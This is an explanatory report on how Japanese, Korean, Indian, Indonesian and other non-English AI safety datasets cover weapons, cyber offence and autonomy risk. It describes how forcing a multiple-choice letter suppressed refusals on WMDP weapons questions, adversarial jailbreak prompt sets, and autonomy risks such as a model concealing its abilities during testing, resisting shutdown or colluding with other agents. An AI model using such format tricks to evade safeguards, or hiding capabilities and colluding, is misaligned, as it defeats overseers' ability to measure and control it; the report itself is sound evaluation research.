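# Weapons, Cyber Offence and Autonomy Risks in Non-English AI Safety Evaluations

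## What safety evaluations measure and when a catastrophic risk counts as covered

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model produces harmful output or could help someone cause harm. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an evaluation usually consists of several hundred to many thousands of prompts and a method for judging the answers. AI companies, universities and government bodies run them to compare models and decide whether a model is fit for release.

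Most of the best-known AI safety tests are in English. Developers and institutes in Japan, Korea, India, Russia, Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa have built others in their own languages, mainly for toxicity, bias, privacy and ordinary crime. Far fewer of these tests check whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid, or whether an AI system might escape human control. Multilingual coverage remains limited, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. How limited it is depends partly on what counts as a test of these dangers.

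### How a safety dataset is made

Builders of safety evaluations begin with a harm taxonomy, a list of harm types that usually has two or three levels. They write prompts for each type, give them to one or more models, and have people or another model judge the answers. AnswerCarefully in Japan and AssurAI in Korea both use this kind of taxonomy.

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows the process on a small scale. The team took five broad risk areas from earlier work, divided them into twelve harm types and about sixty specific risks, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 draft questions for each risk. After filtering, they kept 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. Three annotators then read the replies of six models. Refusals counted as harmless, as did rebuttals of a question's premise and general advice with a suitable disclaimer. Meta's LLaMA-2 gave three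 harmful replies, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 gave 85. The team noted one weakness of the design, which is that a model that refused everything would score best because every question is risky.

MLCommons, an industry consortium for AI benchmarks, follows the same steps on a much larger scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 English prompts spread evenly over twelve hazard categories. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to it. A panel of judge models rates each answer, and humans check a small sample. The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules. MLCommons converts it into a grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system of two good, openly available small models. For the top grade, Excellent, no more than 0.1% of answers can break the rules.

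On the 12,000 confidential prompts, that threshold allows twelve bad answers. The overall grade would be the same whether all twelve concerned nerve gas or defamation. MLCommons also grades each category separately, and readers interested in weapons need those category grades.

### Why some dangers get tests of their own

In this report, the catastrophic-risk categories are CBRN, cyber offence and autonomy risk. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; some lists add high-yield explosives and write CBRNE. Cyber offence means using a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, not ordinary online fraud. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system acts, spreads or resists correction without human control. Some ethics guidelines also use "autonomy" for a user's freedom to make their own choices, which is a separate topic.

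The developers of the most capable models handle these dangers separately from harms such as insults or bad medical advice. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and explained why these risks need a different approach. Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents, but an AI-enabled biological weapon might do irreversible harm the first time, and dangerous abilities may appear in a new model before anyone has prepared safeguards. A framework should therefore link measurements to actions in advance, so that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must have certain protections in place or pause.

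Autonomy risk is also difficult to test because an advanced system might conceal what it can do during an evaluation. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' mitigations for loss of control were vastly underdeveloped, and that most companies offered research directions instead of measures. Regional developers therefore have no finished approach to copy for autonomy risk, whereas weapons and cyber offence at least have an established practice of testing.

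### Refusal, capability and uplift

Evaluators measure three different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose a school holds a Rubik's cube contest and does not want its chatbot to help contestants.

- In a refusal test, a teacher asks the chatbot for help with the cube in many different wordings and counts how often it declines.
- In a dangerous-capability test, the teacher describes scrambled cubes to the chatbot and checks whether the moves it proposes would solve them. Whether it would normally decline is beside the point, and the teacher may switch off the rule against helping beforehand.
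- In an uplift study, the teacher takes pupils who cannot solve a cube, gives half of them web search and the other half web search plus the chatbot, and compares how many succeed.

Tests of capability, refusal and uplift can give different results. The chatbot might solve every cube and never decline, yet give the pupils no advantage because the web is full of good tutorials. Or it might decline nine times out of ten and still greatly help a pupil who keeps asking. With weapons, uplift comes closest to what people fear, but measuring it takes human participants and a careful comparison group. A refusal test needs only prompts and a judge, but it supports only modest claims. Ghosh and colleagues state that their hazard taxonomy was "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

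There is direct evidence that a model's refusals do not reliably show what it is capable of. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 English multiple-choice questions written by experts to gauge hazardous knowledge: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on the whole set in two forms. In the original form, the model picks one of four letters. For the second, the team removed the options, reworded the question where necessary and let the model answer freely, ten times per question for Llama and eight for Qwen.

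When the questions were open-ended, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the questions were multiple-choice, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open-ended attempts. Llama got those questions right about as often as the others, so it had the knowledge to answer them, and whether it did depended on the format.

The team also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate at each layer which word it is about to produce. With multiple choice, Llama's estimated next word shifted abruptly to a letter around layers 15 to 18. In free answers, refusal built up gradually from about layer 11, but this build-up did not occur with multiple choice. Much of the tendency to refuse returned when the team kept the answer options but dropped the instruction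 to reply with a single letter, so the options were not the main cause. Switching off the ten internal components that pushed hardest towards a letter raised the probability of a refusal only from under 1% to about 5%, and the effect did not carry over to Qwen.

Results from two models of this size cannot establish how wide the gap is in the strongest systems, and both models answered most of the questions in either form. Other models probably behave similarly, though. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found across 14 models that forced-choice versions of harmful requests got past refusals. A WMDP score is therefore evidence of what a model knows. An institute in Seoul or Delhi that translated the question set would learn how much hazardous knowledge a model has in Korean or Hindi, but very little about whether the model would refuse to share it.

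### Four levels of coverage

Datasets differ too much for a plain yes or no to the question of whether they cover a catastrophic risk. Four levels capture most of the difference:

- Level 0: the builders do not name the risk.
- Level 1: they name it inside a broader heading, such as "illegal activities".
- Level 2: they give it a category of its own, with refusal prompts.
- Level 3: they measure capability or uplift.

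Each of the three risks gets its own level, so a dataset may be at level 2 for weapons and level 0 for autonomy. The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters because builders may report one result for several kinds of harm. AILuminate, for instance, gives a single grade for nonviolent crimes, a category that covers six kinds of crime, including labour trafficking, money laundering and hacking. A model could handle hacking badly and the other five well, and the grade would not show it.

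The levels record what a benchmark's builders set out to test, not how well they tested it. A benchmark with only ten weak prompts under a weapons heading is still rated level 2. A benchmark at level 3 also doesn't necessarily meet the criteria for level 2. For example, WMDP is rated level 3 for biology, chemistry and cyber offence, but its usual multiple-choice form barely tests refusal.

### The English-language taxonomies

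Dataset builders seldom write a list of harms from scratch, so gaps in an English-language list can carry over into the datasets that borrow it. The table shows the level a refusal dataset would reach if it used each of four such lists unchanged.

| Taxonomy | Weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 1 at most | 1 at most | 0 |
| AIR 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
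| AILuminate | 2 | 1 | 0 |

None of the twelve harm types in Do-Not-Answer is about weapons or cyberattacks, even though the paper opens with offensive cyberattacks and instructions for terrorism as reasons why such tests are necessary. The nearest type is "assisting illegal activities", with 132 questions. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out automation risks because they assumed in 2023 that a text-only model could not operate other software. That assumption no longer holds, since models now routinely work as agents.

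*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is by far the most detailed of the four. It lists 314 risks, extracted line by line from eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China and from 16 company policies. A companion benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), supplies prompts for these risks. Weapons have their own category, and attacks on computer systems, which nearly all the company policies mention, have several.

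The list also has a heading called "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which sounds like autonomy risk but covers people who put a model in charge of critical systems with no human in the loop. The gap arises because the team wanted rules that forbid particular uses, and so excluded the companies' responsible scaling and preparedness policies, in which developers track dangerous abilities. Rules about use are addressed to users, so a taxonomy built from them will tend to miss the danger that a system acts against everyone's wishes.

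Llama Guard is a model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* uses eleven categories. One of them, "indiscriminate weapons", covers all of CBRNE, while hacking, spyware and malware fall under "non-violent crimes" with burglary and money laundering. A later list of fourteen categories adds "code interpreter abuse". *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses that list for a refusal dataset and gives malicious browser extensions as an example of the new category. This addition brings a narrow part of cyber offence up to level 2.

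AILuminate categorises these risks in the same way as Llama Guard 2. Each half of the dataset has 1,000 prompts on indiscriminate weapons. The prompts represent two sorts of user, one who asks outright and one who knows a little about how to mislead a model. Neither is an expert attacker, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get unsafe answers substantially more often. This matters more for weapons than for most other categories, because a person capable of building one is unlikely to be a naive user.

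MLCommons is also extending AILuminate beyond English. In February 2025 it offered the benchmark in English and French and promised Chinese and Hindi for later that year. It has since published results only for English and French. It lists Chinese as available in one place and as still in development in another, and Hindi remains in development. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* calls the Chinese version limited and describes early research on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, with partners that include the Korean AI Safety Institute and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. A pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts combining text and images is under way. The partners write these prompts for each culture instead of translating them from English, and native speakers check them.

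The earlier work on Hindi suggests where local effort goes first. MLCommons allowed its main suppliers to produce Hindi prompts for all twelve categories partly by machine translation. It then chose Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of Indian social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers.

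## What Japanese and Korean safety datasets cover

Early safety datasets in Japanese and Korean each dealt with one kind of harm. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) lists three in Japanese, JBBQ for social bias and two others for factual accuracy. In Korea, KoBBQ and KoSBi tested for social bias. Since 2024, teams in both countries have built datasets that cover many more types of harm and could include catastrophic risks. Korean teams have included weapons, while Japanese teams have mostly kept to the questions that ordinary users ask.

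### Everyday questions in Japan

AnswerCarefully consists of 1,800 Japanese questions, each with a model answer. Contracted annotators wrote the questions by hand. Nobody told them to write about Japan in particular, yet 27% of the questions contain something specific to the country. The team took its harm taxonomy from Do-Not-Answer and, for the second version, cut the lowest level from 61 specific harms to 56. The test set has six questions for each specific harm, 336 in all, and the remaining 1,464 questions are for training.

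Three of the 56 harms come close to weapons or cyber offence. NII-LLMC, the language-model centre of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), defines them roughly as follows:

- Terrorism: making bombs, recruiting terrorists or planning an attack.
- Illegal digital activities: hacking, malware and phishing, but also piracy, cyberbullying and identity theft.
- Cybersecurity vulnerabilities: questions that probe for weaknesses in an organisation's digital systems. This one belongs to a group about leaks of sensitive information, next to classified documents.

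A fourth harm, illegal trade, mentions arms alongside drugs, people and protected species. No definition mentions CBRN, and none concerns autonomy risk.

On the four-level scale, AnswerCarefully is therefore at level 1 for weapons, and only because it includes bombs. It is also mostly at level 1 for cyber offence, but probing for vulnerabilities, a narrow part of cyber offence, has its own line and so reaches level 2. Autonomy risk is at level 0.

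A table in the paper by Suzuki and colleagues matches "assisting illegal activities", one of their harm types, with five AILuminate categories, including "indiscriminate weapons". A question about nerve gas would belong under that harm type, but the match does not show that an annotator wrote one, and none of the specific harms listed there calls for such a question. The only clear overlap between those harms and indiscriminate weapons is bombs, because the AILuminate category includes high-yield explosives.

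Suzuki and colleagues distinguish harmful answers to straightforward questions from deliberate misuse by someone with expertise, and say they started with the former. But AnswerCarefully is also training data, so a topic missing from the list can also be missing from a model's training. The team added the training questions, repeated 16 times, to the data for the Japanese model LLM-jp-13B. Harmful answers on the test fell from 44.5% to 15.3%, and the model remained as useful in general. A developer who relied on AnswerCarefully alone could get this improvement without training the model on any examples about pathogens.

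Version 2.2 adds English translations and notes on which questions refer to Japan, so that teams elsewhere can derive datasets in other languages from it. Those datasets would also lack questions on CBRN and autonomy unless the teams added them.

### How much six questions can show

The three harms closest to weapons and cyber offence account for 18 of the 336 test questions, or 5.4%. Including illegal trade raises the total to 24, or 7.1%. These harms average only six questions each, which is a bigger problem than their small share of the test.

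A model that would give harmful answers to a fraction *p* of all terrorism questions has a (1 − *p*)^6 chance of answering all six test questions safely. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score on the six questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

The same formula gives the bound for other numbers of questions:

| Questions, all answered safely | Highest failure rate still compatible |
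|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Suzuki and colleagues' August 2024 comparison of 12 models, which used the first version of the test, with only three questions per harm. The last row is for ruling out a failure rate above 1% on terrorism alone, which would take nearly as many terrorism questions as the current test has for all 56 harms combined.

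Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the questions are a random sample of what people might ask about terrorism. Annotators who have everyday use in mind will probably write easier questions than a determined attacker would. A failure is more informative than a pass, because even in a short test, a single explanation of how to build a bomb shows that the developer has a fault to fix.

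AnswerCarefully's overall rate, based on 336 questions, is still precise enough to distinguish a careful model from a careless one, and the comparison found large differences between models in use in Japan. But a good overall rate isn't evidence that a model handles questions about bombs or hacking safely.

### A newer Japanese test with images

Researchers at NII and the Institute of Science Tokyo have since built a safety test for models that read images as well as text. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) took 320 of the 400 prompts in an existing English test and had native speakers correct a machine translation of them. They left out the prompts on sex-related crimes, whose images they considered too explicit for annotators, and ten with broken image links. They also collected 82 photographs from Japan to replace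 images of things unfamiliar there.

The English test comes from *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt pairs a short sentence with a photograph, and the harm is clear only when the two are read together. For example, the user asks whether to drink "this", and the photograph shows bleach.

Röttger and colleagues cover 40 hazards. They started from an early MLCommons list but kept only the four categories that best suited an adult chatting with an assistant about things nearby, which left out indiscriminate weapons. None of the 40 hazards concerns CBRN, hacking or AI autonomy. They do include mass violence, terrorism, guns and the production of weapons, so the Japanese version reaches level 1 for weapons at most.

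The wording also limits what the prompts test, because the user always asks "should I" or announces an intention and never asks for instructions. A good answer talks the user out of it. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to ask a chatbot for permission, so even the prompts about guns are a weak test of misuse.

Noe and colleagues had people rate how five models answered up to 80 image prompts each. In Japanese, the share of harmful answers ranged from 3.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 23.8% for InternVL3, an open Chinese model. Half of the prompts came from the two categories that include weapons, but those categories also include theft, drugs and trespassing, so the overall rates don't show how the models handle weapons.

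The low rates also need some care. LLM-JP-4-VL, an open Japanese model, gave harmful answers to only 7.5% of the Japanese prompts, compared with 18.5% in English. But its Japanese answers were often so short that they could hardly be harmful, and raters found just 5% of them acceptable overall. (One of the researchers rated the English answers alone, so the comparison between languages is preliminary.)

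The team also tested how well AI judges can replace human raters by having Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o re-rate 400 of the Japanese answers. Without a reference answer, the judges flagged only 24% to 34% of the answers that people had rated harmful. With a reference answer and the image, GPT-4o flagged 70%, but most of the answers it flagged were false positives. Other judges may do better on other tasks, but most of the Korean results below come from AI judges, so a low rate of harmful answers may partly reflect harmful answers that the judge missed.

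Noe and colleagues have started work on a set of Japan-specific image prompts. These would make the test more Japanese but wouldn't by themselves extend it to weapons of mass destruction.

### Weapons in Korea, with and without cyberattacks

Korean teams have built much larger datasets, and several of these treat weapons as a separate category. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 11,480 prompts for models that produce text, images, video or audio. Researchers at KAIST and other institutions wrote the first tenth as samples, and a data company's crowd workers produced the rest. Kakao, a large Korean internet company, tried out the dataset.

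Two of the taxonomy's 35 risk factors concern weapons or warfare. "Weapon usage and development" has 150 prompts and covers creating, modifying and smuggling weapons. "Military and warfare" has 280 and covers tactics that could violate the laws of war or cause mass casualties. Together they make up 3.7% of the dataset. By comparison, discrimination has 1,000 prompts and privacy has 900.

AssurAI is at level 2 for weapons, with the reservation that neither definition mentions CBRN. A crowd worker could follow the definitions and still fill the whole quota with examples about guns and knives.

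The prompt counts are at least large enough to be useful. If a model answered all 150 weapons prompts safely, the formula above would put its failure rate at no more than 2%. But Lim and colleagues mainly report average safety scores on a scale from 1 to 5, not failure rates. Four open models averaged between 3.3 and 3.9 over the whole text part. A model that is always fairly safe could have the same average as one that is usually perfectly safe but occasionally dangerous, and for weapons, that difference is what matters most.

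AssurAI is at level 0 for cyber offence. Lim and colleagues adapted 30 of their 35 factors from AIR 2024 but kept none of its several categories for attacks on computer systems. Phishing appears only under fraud, as ordinary online crime. A general factor for "other" crimes has 400 prompts, and some of these may well involve hacking, but the factor's definition does not mention it. In the paper's introduction, Lim and colleagues nevertheless give cyberattacks through phishing emails as one reason such datasets are needed.

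This gap arose because the Korean team dropped categories that its English-language source included. Another Korean developer, the telecommunications company KT, consulted the same source and kept cyberattacks. KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) presents the taxonomy the company uses for its own models. The taxonomy draws on AIR 2024, MLCommons and the OpenAI framework that treats catastrophic risks separately from other harms. One of its 11 categories, "Weaponization", explicitly covers firearms, cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure and CBRN weapons.

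KT's taxonomy is at level 2 for weapons but level 1 for cyberattacks, because it groups cyberattacks with firearms and nerve agents under one heading and one score.

However, KT does not publish a separate result for Weaponization. It reports one figure for a group that also includes privacy, copyright and illegal or unethical acts. Mi:dm 2.0, KT's own model, gave safe answers to 94.1% of the harmful prompts in this group. If the four categories had equal shares of the prompts, the model could have failed anywhere from none of the weapons prompts to almost a quarter of them, depending on how many of its unsafe answers were about weapons.

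KT ran a second, harder test with about 30,000 prompts, roughly 95% of them in Korean. The prompts use 38 techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Mi:dm 2.0 gave harmful answers to 40.8% of the prompts in the same group, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 45.7%. The figures again combine weapons with copyright, and outsiders cannot separate the two because the prompts are KT's property.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An et al., 2026), a public dataset from a team at Korea University and KT, fills part of this gap. It applies the same taxonomy to 14,135 prompts that combine images and text, and the paper reports a separate result for each of the 11 categories.

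Weaponization has 1,162 prompts, or 8.2%, the largest confirmed number in any dataset discussed here. However, most of these prompts are variations on a smaller set of questions. Of the total, 920 are rewordings of 92 questions, ten for each, and another 150 combine 50 questions with three kinds of image.

The dataset has two parts. The general part adapts an English test and moves its malware prompts into the Weaponization category, so that category covers cyberattacks. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave no harmful answers in this category, while A.X-4.0-VL-Light, a Korean model, gave them 69.3% of the time.

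The cultural part draws on social issues and online communities in Korea. In this part, Weaponization, a category that most regional datasets lack, had the highest failure rate of all 11 categories for each of the ten open models. The rates ranged from 18.9% for Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK to 78.9% for A.X-4.0-VL-Light.

These figures do not mean that A.X-4.0-VL-Light would help with four out of five requests for a chemical weapon. There are several reasons for caution:

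- The category also counts content that promotes owning firearms, and Kim and colleagues do not split the results by type of weapon.
- Most prompts in the cultural part disguise their intent. Google's Gemma 27B gave harmful answers to 13.4% of the plain questions across all categories, but to between 31% and 74% of the disguised ones, depending on the technique.
- Two AI judges read every answer, and one vote was enough to count it as harmful. Their verdicts agreed with those of people for 81.3% of 300 answers, a sample that deliberately favoured politically and culturally sensitive topics.
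- The judges looked for harmful content. Whether a set of instructions would work is a different matter, and it would take a weapons expert to tell.

Despite these reservations, the results support separate scores. A.X-4.0-VL-Light had an overall failure rate of 43.0% on the cultural part, a little over half its rate for Weaponization.

### Autonomy and LG's "Future Risk"

The taxonomies behind AnswerCarefully, AssurAI and KT's tests do not cover autonomy risk. Their closest entries are about relations between people and chatbots. AnswerCarefully has questions from users who ask a chatbot about its personal life or become emotionally attached to it. KT has a category for output that describes the model as having feelings, consciousness or rights.

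AssurAI has a factor called "loss of human agency and autonomy", with 150 prompts. Lim and colleagues adapted it from a collection of AI risks by MIT FutureTech, a research group. The factor covers users who stop thinking for themselves because they rely too much on AI. A model could do perfectly on all 150 prompts and still resist being shut down.

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean conglomerate LG, comes closer. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) introduces the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, which has 226 risk categories in four domains:

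- Universal Human Values, with 55 categories, such as incitement to violence.
- Social Safety, with 75, such as misinformation and help with crime.
- Korean Sensitivity, with 60, such as territorial disputes and propaganda that breaks the National Security Act.
- Future Risk, with 36, for dangers from rapid technological change.

The technical report's three examples of Future Risk are circumventing AI safety mechanisms, manipulating digital identities, and amplifying distrust. The last two have little to do with autonomy. The first could equally mean an AI system evading its controls or a user tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

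In a fourth, clearer example, LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) mentions "multi-agent collusion" among the emerging threats in its taxonomy. The term usually means that several AI systems coordinate in ways their operators did not intend, which is an autonomy risk. The taxonomy is therefore at least at level 1, and it is at level 2 if collusion has its own category among the 226.

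LG AI Research turned the taxonomy into a test called KGC-Safety, with ten prompts for each category and 2,260 in total. Of every ten prompts, four are plain, two are adversarial, two belong to longer conversations, and two test the model across six languages. GPT-4.1 mini judges each answer against five criteria for its category, and an answer that violates any of them fails.

This design is better for testing harmful speech than autonomy risks. The judge sees only a prompt and a written answer, so the test can show whether a chatbot says acceptable things about collusion. To find out whether AI systems would collude, LG would have to give several of them a shared task and watch what they do.

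Future Risk was nevertheless the hardest domain for three of the five models LG tested. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave safe answers to 62.5% of its prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to 54.7%, and LG's own earlier model EXAONE 4.0 to 46.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 90.3%, and LG's new model K-EXAONE reached 95%. LG built both the test and K-EXAONE and lists the test as in-house, so the 95% is hard for anyone else to confirm.

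Even taken at face value, K-EXAONE's 95% pass rate on Future Risk is compatible with a serious weakness. Future Risk has 360 prompts, so the model failed about 18. If ten of the 360 cover collusion, the failures could include all ten. Even if the model passed all ten, its failure rate on collusion could be as high as 26%, by the same formula as before.

The descriptions of the four domains in LG's taxonomy mention neither weapons nor cyber offence, so they aren't enough to rate its coverage of either. The taxonomy has 226 categories, and both topics could easily be among them, perhaps as forms of help with crime. The accountability report has an appendix on the taxonomy where a reader could check.

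### Coverage by dataset

The table gives the level for each risk. It leaves out ROK-FORTRESS, a Korean test of requests about weapons and terrorism, which has its own section below.

| Dataset | Builder | Prompts | Weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerCarefully | NII and partners | 1,800 (336 for testing) | 1, through bombs only | 1, with a narrow part at 2 | 0 |
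| Japanese version of MSTS | NII and Institute of Science Tokyo | 320 | 1 at most | 0 | 0 |
| AssurAI | KAIST and partners | 11,480 | 2, without mention of CBRN | 0 | 0 |
| KT's attack test | KT | about 30,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| KSAFE-MM | Korea University and KT | 14,135 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| KGC-Safety | LG AI Research | 2,260 | unclear | unclear | at least 1 |

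## What Indian, Southeast Asian, Russian-language, Arabic and African datasets cover

Dataset builders in India, Southeast Asia, Kazakhstan, the Arab world and Africa have concentrated on conflicts in their own societies, such as those over caste, religion, ethnicity and separatism. Only one of their datasets clearly has a category for weapons, and its prompts are still awaiting review. A few list hacking or cybercrime, and none clearly covers autonomy risk. The builders inherited some of these gaps from a list of harms they borrowed, and introduced others themselves.

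### Indian tests of public argument and fraud

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) describes 500 prompts that researchers wrote in English and native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Nepali and Urdu. Both authors work for Oracle in the United States, but they took their topics from India by studying online discussion in Indian languages, controversies in the regional media and the legal limits on speech. The prompts draw on posts from Twitter and its Indian rival Koo, and on rumours that spread through WhatsApp.

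This led to nine categories. Six mostly cover things people say: caste and gender discrimination, religious hate, political manipulation, health misinformation, conspiracy theories and offensive speech. Two contain harmless or ambiguous prompts that test whether a model is too cautious. The last, "harmful instructions", has 51 of the 500 prompts and covers step-by-step guidance for illegal or violent activities.

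In IndicSafe, a request about weapons or hacking could only belong under harmful instructions, and the definition of that category mentions neither. IndicSafe therefore reaches level 1 at most for both. It is at level 0 for autonomy risk, where the closest entry is "AI paranoia", an example of a conspiracy theory. That entry concerns unfounded fears about AI, not how an AI system behaves.

Dataset builders who draw on social media can find many examples for prompts about caste, because people argue about it openly there, but they will rarely find examples of planning a chemical attack, because people who plan one generally don't post about it.

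The test procedure is also better suited to testing for harmful speech than for harmful instructions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited each answer to 200 tokens (word fragments), or about a paragraph in English. That is enough for an insult, but a detailed set of instructions would be cut off near the beginning. GPT-4o judged all 60,000 answers from ten models. Human annotators checked 3,000 of them, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

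At least one developer has used IndicSafe to assess a new model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) presents Evon v3.3, a model for Indian languages, with safety results on IndicSafe and on BBQ, a test of social bias. Evon was right on 86.5% of the IndicSafe examples and did worst on political manipulation and on gender and caste discrimination. The overall score is a poor guide to how Evon handles dangerous requests, because a model that failed every prompt in the harmful instructions category could still score almost 90%.

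*Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents six tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which started from public services. The tests run on open-source software from the UK's AI safety institute and cover academic knowledge, social bias, fraud against public digital services, direct harmful requests, attacks over several turns of conversation, and knowledge of Indian culture.

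None of the ministry's six tests has a category for weapons, although the ministry warns in the introduction that a model might refuse to explain how to build a weapon in English but answer in Bengali or Assamese. The test of direct requests has 50 prompts on cybercrime, violence, fraud, drug synthesis and child exploitation, in English and four Indian languages. Its cybercrime category covers hacking, unauthorised access and malware, and financial fraud is a separate category. That puts the ministry's tests at level 2 for cyber offence and level 0 for weapons.

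The test of public digital services is the most distinctly Indian part. It covers Aadhaar, a biometric identity system with 1.39 billion people enrolled; UPI, a payment network that handles over 23 billion transactions a month; digital lending; and the national translation platform. Some prompts ask for help with fake identity checks or phishing messages, and others ask ordinary questions, such as how to register. A model loses points for helping with fraud or refusing ordinary questions.

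These prompts cover online fraud against individual users, not cyber offence. A model could handle all of them correctly and still assist an attack that shut down the payment network itself, which would be a much larger danger.

Two other parts of the project sound more relevant to catastrophic risks than they are:

- The ministry lists "reward hacking" among its methods of attack. The term usually means that an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which is related to autonomy risk. Here it refers to a user who tells the model that a truly helpful AI would answer.
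- The knowledge test includes computer security and college chemistry. Its questions come from MMLU, a general academic test, so a high score would not show that a model has dangerous knowledge.

So far the ministry has published only a pilot, in which five open models each answered five prompts per test. All five models refused all five direct requests, but by the formula used for AnswerCarefully, a perfect score on five prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Five prompts are also too few to cover every topic in the test in each of its languages. Each model resisted only two to four of the five multi-turn attacks. The ministry calls the results preliminary and recommends at least 50 prompts per test.

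### A weapons category with no confirmed owner

One Indian dataset has a category for weapons. Someone posted it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, from an account with "sarvam" in its name. Sarvam AI, an Indian company that develops language models, says it trained its models on safety data about both standard and India-specific risks, including adversarial prompts that it found by automated means. The dataset would fit that description, but neither the resemblance nor the account name establishes that the company built or approved it.

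The dataset is meant to test how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. It has 3,374 items in English and 22 Indian languages, with 189 dialects and other varieties, and uses 30 methods of attack. Items are single messages or conversations of up to eight turns. Each is labelled with one of 14 types of harm, which follow AILuminate and a recent version of Llama Guard, and one of 19 Indian topics, including caste, religion, technology and defence.

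The dataset is at level 2 for weapons because it has a separate weapons category. Some items in that category concern improvised chemical weapons, which few regional datasets mention. Others are less relevant. One asks the model to argue that India should give up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but an essay on nuclear doctrine would not help anyone build a bomb. Items about attacks on computer systems, such as overloading payment servers, appear under non-violent crimes, which puts the dataset at level 1 for cyber offence. It is at level 0 for autonomy risk, as is AILuminate.

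Every item is marked "pending" in the review column. Until someone checks the prompts, users cannot be sure that the dialects are natural or that the labels are right. The lack of review also makes the dataset weak evidence that Indian developers are testing models for weapons risks.

The scoring is also flawed because the expected response to every item is a refusal. That makes sense for a request about chemical weapons, but many items are political questions for which a balanced answer would be acceptable. As with Do-Not-Answer, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

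In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) at L3Cube-Labs in Pune built a safety filter like Llama Guard, along with the data to train it. They used Google Translate to put examples from Nvidia's Nemotron safety dataset into ten Indian languages. The dataset has about 33,000 entries per language, far more than any other in this section.

IndicGuard takes its 23 harm categories from Aegis 2.0, an English-language taxonomy, so it covers weapons and malware only as far as Aegis 2.0 does. Its material on religion, caste and social identity adds examples that matter in India, but no new kinds of harm.

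Bramhecha and colleagues mainly report the filter's performance on three groups of examples: general harms, culturally sensitive harms and attempts to get around safeguards. Its average score across languages was about 0.88 out of 1. IndicGuard's evaluation differs from a refusal test because a filter can recognise a dangerous request that the chatbot behind it would have answered.

### Descendants of Do-Not-Answer

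Do-Not-Answer is the source for datasets in Indonesian, Kazakh, Russian and Arabic, as well as Japan's AnswerCarefully. Its closest category to weapons or hacking is "assisting illegal activities".

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same five risk areas and adds a sixth for Indonesia. The new area has seven harm types, including religion, ethnic customs, separatism, misuse of the state ideology Pancasila, and claims about the supernatural. The team translated the general prompts from existing English datasets and wrote 321 Indonesian ones by hand. It then used QwQ-32B to generate more, and people checked the results. The team chose this less capable model because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to generate such sensitive material.

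The first version has 2,514 prompts, of which 199 (7.9%) are about illegal activities and 217 are about the supernatural. A second version presents 500 of the prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Its 380 prompts on illegal activities consist of 76 requests, each written in all five varieties.

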